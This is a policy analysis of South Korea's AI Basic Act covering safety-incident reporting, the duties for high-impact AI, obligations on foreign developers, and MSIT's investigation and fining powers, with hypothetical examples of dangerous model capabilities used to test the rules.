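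The final report could be the most informative document MSIT ever receives about a model, but it would arrive only after people had been hurt. To explain the cause of the harm, a developer may have to describe an ability it had known about since testing. In the section on remaining risk, the developer would have to state whether the model still had that ability.

### Can a test result be an incident?

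On the ordinary reading, a dangerous ability found in testing is not a safety incident. The test used a simulated water plant, so it harmed nobody and never endangered the public. The model also didn't malfunction, since it broke in as the testers had asked.

A literal reading of the definitions gives a different answer. The draft defines a risk as a *possibility* of harm, and an incident as a case in which a risk actually materialises. Combining the two makes an incident a case in which a possibility of harm arises. A developer that learns its model can disable a water plant has therefore arguably discovered an incident, even before release, because the definition of risk covers the whole life cycle.

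This reading is probably wrong, although it would suit a government that wants early warning. It makes the word "actually" almost meaningless and turns nearly every risk into an incident. A developer would have to report each serious risk within 24 hours of finding it, so the regular submission would mostly repeat what the ministry already knew. The final report must also cover the extent of the damage and a plan to prevent a recurrence, which a company can't provide if nothing has happened yet. BSA, which would have good reason to oppose such a broad duty, assumes that the definition refers to risks that have become real.

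The part of the definition about public safety gives a slightly better argument. The Korean word it uses for harm, 위해, combines the characters for danger and harm, so it might cover serious danger to people who are still unhurt. Suppose thieves steal a copy of the model that can break into water plants. No one has been injured, but the public is in danger because of what the model can do, and the developer would have to explain that ability to show why the theft was serious. But a theft isn't obviously a "malfunction or similar cause", so even this case is uncertain.

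It is also unclear whether the definition covers deliberate misuse after release. If a criminal uses a model to attack a water plant, people may die even though the model worked as designed. BSA assumes that AI safety incidents include malicious use, and it would make little sense for the duty to cover a chatbot's mistakes but not a successful attack. The words "or similar cause" are probably broad enough to include misuse, but MSIT could settle the question by naming it in the definition.

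A test can also become an incident by accident. Suppose the engineers forget to disconnect the test computer from the internet, and the model breaks into a real water plant and cuts off a town's supply. The developer would almost certainly have to report this within 24 hours. If the computer had been offline, the model would have had the same ability, but the developer would have had no incident to report. Requiring developers to report near misses would close some of this gap. Airlines report certain close calls between aircraft even when nobody is injured.

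### BSA's objections

BSA agrees that only serious events should trigger an incident report, but it doubts that the draft achieves this. Its best example is the phrase "basic rights", because South Korea's Constitution protects many rights, including equality, the choice of occupation, privacy, free expression, reputation and property. A chatbot that falsely calls someone a thief may damage that person's reputation, and on a literal reading the company would have 24 hours to report it. The draft also doesn't make clear whether a violation of "bodily safety" requires a physical injury or how bad the injury must be.

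BSA expects that companies unsure of the definition would report too much. Their engineers would spend time on forms during an emergency, and officials would have to find the few real dangers among many reports of wrong answers and minor faults. This worry is reasonable, but the problem may be smaller than BSA suggests, because the duty covers only systems that already pose broad and serious risks, and only a handful of developers would have to report.

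BSA proposes counting only concrete harm, with a minimum amount for property damage. It cites the EU's AI Act and California's law as examples, but its proposal is narrower than either. According to BSA, the EU definition also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. California's definition covers some deception that hurts nobody. Under BSA's proposal, an AI system that shut down a power grid for an hour without injuring anyone might not count. Adding disruption to essential services, loss of control and theft of a dangerous model to BSA's categories would make the list no harder to apply.

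BSA also argues that companies might assess fewer risks if they had to report every risk that materialised. This objection matters most for capability findings, because a company that stops looking for dangerous abilities has no findings to include in its regular submission either. However, avoiding assessments would give a company little legal protection. The draft's definition of risk doesn't depend on whether the company assessed it, so a danger the company ignored would still be an incident when it materialised, and the company would also have failed in its duty to identify risks.

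In practice, a company could still be tempted to avoid assessing risks. A written assessment is evidence that the company knew about a danger, which would be embarrassing after an accident. A company that never studied a risk may also not recognise it when it occurs, so the 24-hour reporting period might never begin. MSIT could reduce the temptation by treating an earlier assessment as a sign of good faith when it decides how to respond to an incident.

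### When the clock starts, and for whom

Under the draft, the 24 hours start when a company becomes aware of an incident. BSA asks whether this means when the company first suspects an incident, reasonably believes that one has occurred, or confirms it. In the water plant example, these could be three different days if the developer receives a complaint about the water on 8 March, sees records on 10 March that make an AI malfunction the likely cause, and confirms this on 15 March.

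| When the clock starts | First report due | First response due | Final report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion, 8 March | 9 March | 16 March | 24 March |
| Reasonable belief, 10 March | 11 March | 18 March | 26 March |
| Confirmation, 15 March | 16 March | 23 March | 31 March |

BSA wants the reporting period to start at confirmation, which would put the first report a week later than if it started at suspicion. This would spare the ministry some false alarms, but a company could delay its report by investigating slowly. Starting at suspicion would produce more false alarms, since large AI developers receive complaints every day and most turn out to be nothing. Reasonable belief is the best compromise because it gives the developer time to look at the evidence without letting it wait for certainty.

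The draft also doesn't make clear which company has to report. If the firm that runs the water plant's software never tells the developer about the accident, the developer can't report it. BSA asks MSIT not to hold companies responsible for incidents they could not reasonably have known about. The draft partly does this already, because the deadline doesn't start until a company is aware of the incident. It might help more to require firms that use a covered model to tell its developer about serious incidents, because otherwise a developer could stay unaware by not asking its customers.

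Two companies might also know about the same incident and each assume the other had reported it. MSIT could solve this by making the developer responsible for the report unless the companies agree otherwise in writing. For a modified model, the company that brought it under the safety duty would take the developer's place.

### Whether 24 hours is too short

BSA considers the deadlines too short, especially the 15 days for the final report. In that time a company has to find the cause, measure the damage, remove the remaining risk and plan how to prevent a recurrence. Large AI models are hard to understand even for the people who build them, so a developer may well need longer to find out why one failed. Under pressure, it might submit the first plausible explanation. BSA would replace the fixed deadline with a duty to submit the final report as soon as practicable.

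BSA's complaint is stronger for the final report than for the first. Within 24 hours, the company only has to report that an incident occurred, which should take a few lines. MSIT could then warn others while the danger is still spreading. Early warning is especially valuable for AI because many products may use the same model. If a fault causes one water plant to add too much chlorine, other plants that use the model may do the same the next day, and their operators would want to know before the developer finishes its analysis.

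Australia's experience after the AI agent broke into a government website supports this view. The government later judged OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and has since announced plans for mandatory incident reports, ZDNet Korea reported. Australia had received a warning, but OpenAI had largely decided what to disclose, so the government concluded that disclosure should be a legal duty. South Korea's three reports would at least specify what a company has to explain.

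BSA notes that the EU gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system, 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and 2 days for widespread violations or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. MSIT would in effect apply California's 24-hour deadline to every incident.

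The deadline is less unusual in South Korea, where a rule in force since August 2024 gives online service providers 24 hours to report a cyber intrusion. Many of them should already have people on call who can send a report. BSA itself asks MSIT to let companies use their existing procedures, such as those based on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or ISO/IEC 27035, to deal with remaining risks and prevent a recurrence. This would avoid duplicate work when an incident is also a cyberattack, but it would help less if a model gave dangerous medical advice, because cybersecurity procedures don't explain how to find out why a model was wrong.

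A good compromise would keep the 24-hour notice for incidents that threaten life or essential services, give developers a few days to report other incidents, and let the final report on day 15 be provisional. Officials would still get an explanation by a fixed date, and developers could correct it later.

### The Notice and the first submissions

MSIT has been working on the detailed rules for more than a year. It published drafts of two notices and five guidelines on 17 September 2025, according to *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025), a newsletter from the Seoul law firm BKL. BSA complained in August 2026 that the draft Notice doesn't explain how it fits with the guideline. Companies could therefore have a binding notice and an advisory guideline on the same subject, without being told which to follow if they differ.

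There is no public sign that MSIT has adopted, changed or formally postponed the Notice since then. ZDNet Korea's article of 14 November 2026 describes the steps in Article 32 and the submission to the minister but doesn't mention the Notice or its deadlines. MSIT may be waiting for its study group, as BSA requested, or it may be late. Until it announces a decision, the 24-hour rule is best treated as a proposal.

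The National Assembly could also change the duties before the ministry finishes. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 other lawmakers introduced one of the pending amendment bills on 25 June. It covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to 안, companies would have to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the security and malfunction risks of connecting it to outside systems. These rules could prevent some incidents, but the article mentions no requirement to report what an agent can do.

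No company is publicly known to have submitted results under Article 32 either, as would be expected if the government was right in January that no model met the conditions. Around that time, the broadcaster SBS reported a ministry estimate that the Act as a whole applied to about 1,800 of the country's roughly 2,500 AI companies (*AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*, 2026). The ministry therefore had many companies to advise on other parts of the Act, even though it expected no safety submissions.

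Companies' questions also suggest that they have been busy with other matters. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, and 212 of them (46%) concerned the transparency duty, according to Electronic Times's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). The newspaper reports that companies are still confused about labels for AI-generated content and the test for high-impact AI.

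No submissions have been made public, but a developer may have sent one privately, and the ministry may have good reasons not to publish it. The ministry could still publish the number of submissions without disclosing their contents. If that number were still zero after several more models had passed 10^26 FLOP, lawmakers would know to ask how developers and officials were interpreting the other two conditions.

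## South Korea's high-impact AI duties and why little of their paperwork reaches government

South Korea's safety duty may not yet apply to any model, but the AI Basic Act also regulates AI by its use, whatever the model's size. A company that offers high-impact AI, such as software that decides who gets a loan, must manage the system's risks, explain its results and keep records for five years. Those records could contain a lot of information about what the system can do, but the company doesn't have to file them with MSIT.

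### What makes a system high-impact

A system is high-impact if it may seriously affect or endanger people's lives, bodily safety and basic rights, and if someone uses it in a field that the Act lists. MSIT's guideline on impact assessments, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), reproduces the list:

- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- the provision and running of health care
- medical devices, including digital ones
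- the safe management of nuclear material and nuclear facilities
- the analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgements that seriously affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- the main operations of vehicles, transport facilities and traffic systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, such as who qualifies for a public service
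- the assessment of pupils from nursery to secondary school

The government can add fields by presidential decree. The boundaries of the listed fields are sometimes odd. For example, they include software that grades a 17-year-old's school essay but not software that grades a first-year university student's.

An AI system isn't high-impact just because it is used in a listed field. A chatbot that directs visitors around a hospital is part of health care, but it could hardly do anyone serious harm. Under the draft Enforcement Decree, a minister deciding whether a system is high-impact must consider the effect, severity and frequency of the danger, and any special features of the field. The draft sets no scores or cut-offs, so a company can't calculate whether its system qualifies, as it can under a rule based on training compute.

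MSIT has also described the category more narrowly than the Act does. In January 2026, The Korea Herald reported that high-impact AI meant fully automated systems, which make decisions without human intervention. The Act's definition doesn't mention automation. If the ministry requires full automation, a company could avoid the duties by having an employee approve each decision, even if the employee accepts nearly everything the system recommends.

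### Asking the ministry to confirm

Before it offers a product, a company must review whether its AI is high-impact. MSIT revised its guideline for this review on 29 January 2026, a week after releasing the first version, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*. A company that decides its system is high-impact can simply start carrying out the duties, as MSIT explains in its guideline for operators, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (2026). Companies don't have to tell the ministry what they decide, whether or not they find their system to be high-impact.

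A company that is unsure whether its AI system is high-impact may ask the minister to confirm. Under the draft Decree, it sends a request form with overviews of the product and the training data, material showing how the system is used and what results it produces, and any other helpful documents.

MSIT has 30 days to answer. It can extend this once, by up to 30 days, if it explains why in writing. A company that disagrees with the answer has 10 days to ask for a second review. The minister must then consult a committee of experts, which is optional in the first review, and reply within 30 days. If everyone uses all the time available, the company gets its final answer 100 days after applying.

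Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, expects the wait to delay some new services. Neither Article 33 nor the draft Decree requires a company to hold back its product in the meantime, but a cautious company probably would. Companies that use the procedure may therefore launch later than those that rely on their own judgement.

### The duties and who sees the results

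Article 34 sets out five main duties. MSIT can specify the details in a notice but can only recommend that companies follow the notice. The Enforcement Decree determines what companies must publish and how long they must keep their records.

| Duty | Sent to MSIT? | Shown to users | Published | Kept on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | No | Information about risks, which companies should try to provide | Main points, such as the policy and who is responsible | Evidence of the measures, for 5 years |
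| Explanation | No | Reasons for results, as far as technically possible | Main points of the plan for giving explanations | Evidence of the measures, for 5 years |
| User protection | No | How to complain, object or seek help | The protection plan | Evidence of the measures, for 5 years |
| Human oversight | No | The supervisor's contact details | The supervisor's name and contact details | Evidence of the measures, for 5 years |
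| Written records | No | Nothing beyond the items above | Nothing beyond the items above | The whole file, for 5 years |
| Impact assessment (effort only) | No | If the company chooses | If the company chooses; MSIT encourages it | If the company chooses; MSIT encourages it |

Risk management is the duty most likely to produce capability findings. As under the safety duty, the company has to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life. The operators' guideline gives the example of the "responsible scaling policies" of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A developer with such a policy defines which abilities its current safeguards can handle, and stops releasing or scaling up its AI beyond that point until the safeguards improve. This is good advice for finding dangerous abilities early, but a company that follows it still has to publish only the main points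 of its risk plan.

The explanation duty covers the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data. In the guideline's example, a company explains that its software flagged a chest X-ray because of an unusual shadow, and warns that the software is less accurate for rare diseases. Such an explanation helps a patient or doctor, but it mostly concerns the system's limits in its intended use. A company is unlikely to mention an unexpected ability unrelated to X-rays.

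User protection includes testing for known or reasonably foreseeable risks, defending the system against attacks, monitoring it in use and compensating people it harms. For human oversight, the company has to decide when a person should step in, and it must provide a way to stop the system in an emergency. The guideline says oversight doesn't require someone to watch the system around the clock.

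Companies can publish the required information on a website or post it at their offices, and they may leave out trade secrets. The guideline advises companies worried about secrets to focus more on how they manage risk and protect users' rights than on technical specifications. An official reading these disclosures would therefore learn whom to contact about each system, but very little about what it can do. MSIT can demand the underlying records in a fact-finding investigation, but it would need a reason to start one.

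The records may also be at a different company. Suppose a software firm offers clinics a diagnostic system that another company developed. If the developer has already handled risk management, explanation and user protection, that work counts toward the firm's own duties as long as the firm doesn't significantly change what the system does. The firm can ask the developer for the material it needs, but the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate.

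Companies also get credit for equivalent steps they take under certain other laws, so a sector regulator may know more than MSIT does. For example, a separate law lets the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety study how digital medical products affect public health.

### Impact assessments

Under Article 35, a company "must make efforts" to assess how a high-impact product could affect people's basic rights before offering it. This is weaker than a duty to complete an assessment, and much weaker than a duty to file one. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it.

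The draft Decree lists what an assessment should contain, including who might be affected, which rights are at stake, how people use the system, and how the company would prevent or repair harm. The impact-assessment guideline turns this into a form in which the company describes how the system works and how it could go wrong, and rates the size, duration and likelihood of each effect.

One of the guideline's invented examples is a service that scores job applicants using their CVs, interviews and public social media posts. The sample assessment rates the possible effect on equality as high and long-lasting, with a medium likelihood, because the training data may reflect old prejudices. Its proposed remedies include removing variables such as sex, region and religion, and regularly checking the results for bias. An official reading this would understand how the service might treat applicants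 unfairly. The form has no place for a general test of what the underlying model can do, although a company could include a dangerous ability as one of its scenarios.

An assessment can still reach part of the government if a company wants a contract or advice. Public bodies must give preference to products whose makers have carried out an assessment, and they may ask to see the results before buying. A company might also discuss a draft with the Korea Information Society Development Institute, the public institute that MSIT chose to advise on assessments.

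### A small hiring tool and a powerful general model

The high-impact rules depend on how people use AI, so the same ability can matter in one product and not in another. The impact-assessment guideline gives the example of software that recognises patterns and makes predictions. In an intensive care unit, the main danger is that it misses a sign that a patient is getting worse, while in a chatbot that answers patients' questions, it is a leak of private data.

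Suppose Company H builds a tool that reads job applications and automatically rejects the weakest half. It runs on a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. Training took about 9×10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/11,000 of the safety duty's threshold. The model can't write a working computer virus or plan an attack. But Company H has to carry out all five duties, because hiring is a listed field, the tool can seriously affect people's chances of getting work, and nobody reviews the rejections.

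Company G trains a general model with 8×10^25 FLOP and discovers in testing that it can break into well-defended company networks. It sells the model as an assistant for writing and programming. Neither use is on the list, so the model isn't high-impact. That wouldn't change if a criminal used it to attack a power station, because the list's energy entry covers AI used to supply energy. The model is also below the compute threshold, so Company G doesn't have to submit anything under the safety duty either.

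Suppose a third company builds Company G's model into the controls of a drinking-water plant. The new system is probably high-impact. Under the operators' guideline, a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes that system's developer, because it has significantly changed the model's purpose. The third company takes on the duties, and Company G still has none under these rules. The third company might discover the hacking ability in its tests, but it would keep the result in its own records.

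Defining high-impact AI by its use makes sense for protecting the people AI makes decisions about. A biased tool harms the applicants it rejects whatever the size of its model. The definition is much less useful for learning about dangerous abilities, because a developer may discover them before anyone has chosen a use for the model. Adding a field by decree would help only a little, because the government would still have to define the field by how people use AI.

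### About ten requests in eight months

When the Act took effect, MSIT believed that no service in South Korea was high-impact. According to The Korea Herald, the ministry told reporters that fully self-driving cars, at level 4 or above, might qualify later. A level 4 car can drive itself within set conditions without a person ready to take over.

This view makes more sense if the ministry counts only fully automated systems. South Korea already has AI hiring tools, including Viewinter HR, which evaluates video interviews and appears in MSIT's operators' guideline as an example of how to gather user feedback. Hiring is on the Act's list, so the ministry must have excluded such tools for another reason, most likely that a recruiter makes the final decision. But a low score can still determine whether an applicant is rejected, even if a recruiter formally makes the decision, and the Act's wording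 is broad enough to cover that case.

By September 2026, companies had asked MSIT to confirm the status of only ten or so systems, according to Seoul Shinmun. The newspaper doesn't report how many the ministry found to be high-impact. Even if every request came from a different company, those companies would make up at most about 1% of the 1,800 that MSIT thought the Act covered.

The low number doesn't prove that few systems are high-impact. Asking is optional, a positive answer brings new duties, and MSIT has largely suspended investigations for at least the first year. A company with a borderline product has little to gain by asking now, unless it expects the answer to be no or a customer wants written proof.

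MSIT expects more questions as AI spreads in medicine, transport, public services and education. It is revising the guideline for identifying high-impact AI and the one on operators' duties, and is collecting cases of harmful side effects to make the criteria more specific. An official told Seoul Shinmun that the internal target was January 2027 and that the ministry would publish the new versions by the end of June 2027.

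Clearer criteria should help companies review their own systems, but they could also reduce the number of confirmation requests, since fewer companies would be unsure. A guideline can't create a filing duty, but if MSIT wants more information, the new version could at least recommend that companies attach their main safety test results when they ask for confirmation.

### What a request could reveal about capability

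A confirmation request is the only step in the high-impact rules that gives MSIT a company's own documents before any investigation. The request could also come early, because the company has to review its system before offering the product. If Company H requested confirmation for its hiring tool, officials would see what data it was trained on and how it scores applicants. They might notice that it rejects women more often than men with the same experience.

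They would be much less likely to learn about a general ability of the underlying model. The required material covers how the product works and what results it produces, so a company can answer fully without testing whether the model can hack a network or help make a weapon. A company that bought the model from someone else may not know whether it can do these things. The draft Decree lets the minister ask other agencies for their opinions, but its confirmation procedure includes no power to order new tests.

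The government would have its best chance of learning about a dangerous ability from a system in a field such as energy, water or nuclear safety. A company that wanted to connect a powerful model to a water plant might send officials test results showing how the model responds to malicious instructions, and officials could ask the Korean AISI what the results meant. But the company would send them only if it was unsure whether its system was high-impact, and a company that runs AI inside a water plant has less reason to be unsure than most. If it decided on its own that the rules applied, it would carry out the duties and keep the test results in its own records.

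## How South Korea reaches foreign developers and compels an answer

Foreign companies train most of the models that might exceed 10^26 FLOP, so the safety duty would achieve little if it covered only conduct within South Korea. Article 4 of the AI Basic Act applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users in South Korea. A Californian developer that sells a chatbot to people in Busan has to follow the Act even if it has no employees in South Korea.

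*South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, says that indirect effects on the South Korean market may be enough for the Act to apply. On this reading, the Act might cover a company that doesn't offer its AI in South Korea. For example, a developer might keep its newest model in-house and use it to write software that it sells in Seoul. The model arguably affects the South Korean market, although no customer there uses it. This reading would help a government interested in capability findings, because developers may use a powerful model internally for months before release. But a company could reasonably reply that the software, not the model, affects the market.

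A model still in testing abroad is even harder to bring under Article 4, since it doesn't yet affect anyone in South Korea. If the developer later releases it there, the safety duty covers the model's whole life cycle, including those earlier tests. The Act also exempts AI used only for national defence or security, such as a hacking system built solely for an army, no matter how dangerous it is.

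### Who needs a domestic representative

Some foreign companies with no address or business office in South Korea must appoint a *domestic representative*, a person or firm in the country that deals with MSIT for them. According to Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration, the final Enforcement Decree requires this of a company that meets any one of three thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
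- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

A company below all three must still appoint a representative if MSIT has fined it for ignoring an order.

Accounts differ on whether the second threshold counts only domestic sales. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) describes it that way, while the law firm and the US agency mention only AI services, without a geographical limit. If worldwide revenue counts, almost any developer that sells access to a frontier model will qualify. The threshold is low even if only South Korean sales count, because about 28,000 subscribers paying 30,000 won a month would be enough.

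All three thresholds use figures from the previous year, so they can miss a fast-growing newcomer. If a start-up with no earlier revenue launches a chatbot in February 2027 and has 5 million daily users in South Korea by April, it won't meet any threshold until January 2028, almost a year after launch.

Korea JoongAng Daily reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Google met the criteria for having to appoint a representative. It didn't report that either had appointed one, and it is unclear which companies have done so since.

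### What the representative does

According to Shin & Kim, the representative submits the results of the developer's safety work, asks MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact AI, and supports the developer's safety measures for high-impact systems. Because it submits the safety results, the representative would be the official route for a large foreign developer's capability findings to reach the ministry.

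The list of the representative's tasks doesn't mention safety incidents. If MSIT adopts the 24-hour deadline in its draft Notice, a developer in another time zone might want its representative to send the first report, and the ministry would presumably accept it. Incident reporting would still be worth adding to the list, because a company shouldn't have to work out who may file a report while people are in danger.

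A representative may know little about the model. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, which covers the September 2025 draft, says the representative can be a company or a law firm. A law firm can forward a document, but if an official asks why a model's success rate in a hacking test rose from 10% to 70%, the firm will have to pass the question on to the developer.

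South Korea has had a similar problem with privacy law. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that foreign companies could name unrelated third parties as their representatives, which one lawmaker called "formal" compliance. The National Assembly has since changed that law so that a foreign company with a unit in South Korea must name that unit and supervise it from headquarters. A similar rule in the AI Basic Act would help, especially if the representative also had to put MSIT in touch with the developer's safety staff.

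Under Article 36(3), if a developer's representative breaks the Act, the law treats the developer as having broken it. BSA wants the Decree to state that the representative is only a point of contact and bears no legal liability, because qualified firms may refuse the job if they could be held liable. This seems sensible, and the ministry would still get the same information.

### A frontier developer below every threshold

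A developer that doesn't need a representative may still have to submit safety results, because the safety duty doesn't depend on revenue or user numbers. Suppose Company L, a foreign laboratory funded by investors, trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP. It earns 5 billion won a year and has 200,000 daily users in South Korea. If its model meets the other two conditions, Company L itself has to send its results to the minister.

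This is possible because investors can pay for training long before a company has a product or any revenue. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million hours on a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $56 million, and Company L's run costs twice as much.

If Company L sends nothing, MSIT has no one in South Korea to contact. The ministry can write to the company's headquarters and fine the company if it ignores a formal order. The fine triggers the duty to appoint a representative, but a company that has ignored both the order and the fine may well ignore that duty too.

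Collecting the fine would also be difficult, since courts generally don't enforce another country's administrative fines. Company L might still cooperate if it wanted to sell more in South Korea. A separate rule could require any developer covered by the safety duty to give MSIT a contact address, whatever its revenue. This would take little effort and would close most of the gap.

### What an investigation can obtain

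Under Article 40, MSIT can open a *fact-finding investigation* when it discovers or suspects a breach of certain duties, or when it receives a report or complaint about one. These duties are the labelling of AI-generated content, the main duties for high-impact AI, and the safety duty, including the submission of results. Officials can demand relevant material, visit a company's premises, and examine business records and other documents.

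Suppose outside researchers estimate that a foreign developer used 3×10^26 FLOP to train a new model, and MSIT has received no submission. The estimate gives MSIT reason to suspect a breach. The developer may answer that its model poses no broad and serious risk, so the duty doesn't apply. MSIT can then ask for the test records behind that conclusion, which might contain the capability finding that the developer never submitted.

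However, MSIT can demand documents only if it suspects a breach, and a company can build a dangerous model without committing one. Company G's model could break into well-defended networks, but it fell outside both the safety duty and the high-impact rules. Even if an employee sent MSIT the test results, they would show no breach that Article 40 covers, so the ministry would have no basis for demanding the rest of the file.

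The published accounts of Article 40 also describe access to existing documents and premises. They don't mention a power to make a company run a new test or give officials a copy of the model. A developer that never tested its model's hacking ability could hand over all its records without revealing anything about that ability.

Visits are of little use against a developer with no premises in South Korea, because officials can't enter an office in San Francisco without permission. A company with a data centre or laboratory near Seoul is much easier to inspect. BSA argues that this could discourage investment in the country. MSIT therefore has the strongest powers over the companies with the closest ties to South Korea, which may not be the ones with the most dangerous models.

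The draft Decree of late 2025 lets MSIT skip an investigation when it already has enough evidence or when a complaint has an improper purpose, such as private gain or obstructing officials' work. Asia Business Daily reports that the ministry based these exceptions on existing laws on administrative investigations and civil petitions.

Companies could use the second exception against whistleblowers. An engineer who reports a hidden test result may also be in a dispute with the company over pay or dismissal, and the company could say the engineer complained for private gain, even if the result was genuine. Officials could still investigate, because the exception only permits MSIT to decline, but the Decree would be clearer if it required them to judge the evidence separately from the motive.

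### Orders and fines

If an investigation confirms a breach, MSIT can issue a corrective order. The Future of Privacy Forum says these orders require a company to stop the breach and correct it. MSIT would probably order a developer that had submitted nothing to submit its results by a certain date.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine under Article 43(1): failing to tell users in advance about AI, failing to appoint a required representative, and ignoring an order. The Korea Herald's report that the government fines only companies that ignore orders is therefore not quite right.

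| Breach | Does the investigation power cover it? | When can MSIT impose a fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI | No | Immediately |
| Not appointing a required representative | No | Immediately |
| Not labelling AI-generated content | Yes | After the company ignores an order |
| Not carrying out the main duties for high-impact AI | Yes | After the company ignores an order |
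| Not managing risks under the safety duty | Yes | After the company ignores an order |
| Not submitting safety results | Yes | After the company ignores an order |

A developer therefore can't be fined just for failing to submit its safety results. It can wait until MSIT notices, investigates and orders it to submit them, then meet the order's deadline and pay no fine. A foreign developer that fails to appoint a representative can be fined without such an order, even though the representative's most important job is to submit those results.

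The maximum fine of 30 million won is tiny for a large developer. A company with revenue of 1 trillion won a year, the first threshold for a representative, takes in that much in about 16 minutes. OpenAI's chief financial officer said that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI took in the equivalent of the maximum fine about every 32 seconds.

Large companies may still want to avoid an investigation, which BSA warns can expose sensitive information, disrupt a company's work and damage its reputation. These risks probably deter an established company more than the fine does. The International Trade Administration also refers to suspension orders, and an order that stopped a company from offering its model in South Korea could cost it far more than 30 million won. But the only penalty mentioned in these accounts for ignoring such an order is the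 same small fine.

Other laws may give the government more leverage over foreign developers. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of privacy law. But the regulator can't take this step merely because a model is good at hacking.

### The grace period

MSIT has suspended most enforcement for at least a year from 22 January 2026. In September 2025, the ministry planned to suspend only fines, leaving investigations and corrective orders available. BSA objected in December that companies would still bear the burden of investigations, and asked the government to suspend the Act's duties themselves. Yoo reported that MSIT refused, but by January the ministry had extended the suspension to investigations and corrective orders.

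During the grace period, MSIT can still investigate highly exceptional cases involving serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Both examples are safety incidents, so a developer that hides a capability finding is unlikely to face an investigation during that period. If the model later causes a death, MSIT could investigate and might then discover what the developer knew.

The duties have still applied since January 2026. A covered developer that submits nothing during the grace period is breaking the law, though it faces almost no risk of a penalty. Suppose a developer releases a covered model in October 2026 and MSIT notices in December that it has received no results. If the grace period ends on 22 January 2027, the ministry can open an investigation that day. If the investigation takes two months and the order gives the developer 30 days to comply, the developer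 can submit its results as late as about 21 April, more than six months after the release, without paying a fine.

MSIT promised a grace period of at least a year, so 22 January 2027 is the earliest it could end. Officials told The Korea Herald that they might extend it in response to international standards and market conditions. It is unclear whether the ministry has decided to do so, and a company would need to check for an announcement before assuming that enforcement will start on that date or stay suspended after it.

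The length of the grace period could also vary by industry and company size, according to a September 2025 article in Asia Business Daily. This would be a good way to treat the safety duty differently from the rest of the Act. A start-up that labels AI-generated pictures may need more time to prepare, but a company that can pay for 10^26 FLOP of compute has enough money to prepare a report. MSIT could end the suspension for the safety duty first without affecting the vast majority of companies the Act covers.

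### Should the powers be narrower or stronger?

Industry has worried about investigations since before the Act took effect. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, from April 2025, reported concern that a single investigation could cripple an AI start-up. The government responded with the exceptions in the draft Decree, but BSA still objects that officials can investigate on a suspicion or complaint alone, without proof of a breach or harm.

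BSA asks that officials be required to have reasonable grounds to believe a breach has occurred, that a complaint alone not be enough, and that a court approve visits to a company's premises in advance. It also wants clear criteria for improper complaints and a way to appeal. Otherwise, a competitor could file a complaint just to make a rival open its files.

Asking for court approval before visits is reasonable, because a visit is intrusive and a judge could decide quickly in an emergency. The demand for reasonable grounds is more of a problem if it also applies to document requests, because the evidence that a developer left out a dangerous test result is usually inside the company. MSIT might have only an outside estimate of compute or a vague tip from an employee. A better rule would let officials request specific documents on a modest suspicion, but require stronger evidence and a judge's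 approval before they enter a building.

In its October 2025 comments on the draft rules, BSA made a more far-reaching proposal that companies keep their safety documents in-house and submit them to MSIT only once an investigation into actual harm had begun. This would effectively end the filing duty. The ministry would receive a developer's test results only after an accident, when it could have demanded them anyway, and would receive none for models that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

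Civil society groups, by contrast, have criticised the government for favouring industry in the draft Decree. Lee reports criticism of the Act's focus on process. Both criticisms support stronger enforcement, since a government has little reason to trust company paperwork it can't check.

The National Assembly could strengthen MSIT's powers without imposing the heavy penalties that start-ups fear. It could let MSIT immediately fine companies that fail to submit safety results, and set the maximum fine for that breach as a share of revenue. If the maximum were 1%, a company with revenue of 1 trillion won could be fined up to 10 billion won, more than 300 times the current maximum. The change would affect very few companies, because very few can train a model above the compute threshold.

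A larger fine could also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities if they feared punishment for what they found. The law could avoid this by fining developers only for failing to submit results on time, however alarming the results are.

### The study group on reforming the Act

The study group that MSIT launched in March 2026, about two months after the Act took effect, could consider such changes. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* describes it as a formal forum for industry, academia and civil society, so companies were discussing how to change the rules while MSIT had suspended most enforcement of them.

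There is no clear sign that the group has agreed on a proposal for the safety duty. On 24 August, BSA still described the work on revising the Act as unfinished. BSA expects the group to discuss who has to submit results. If the duty were narrowed and enforcement stayed as weak as it is, the ministry would receive even less information.

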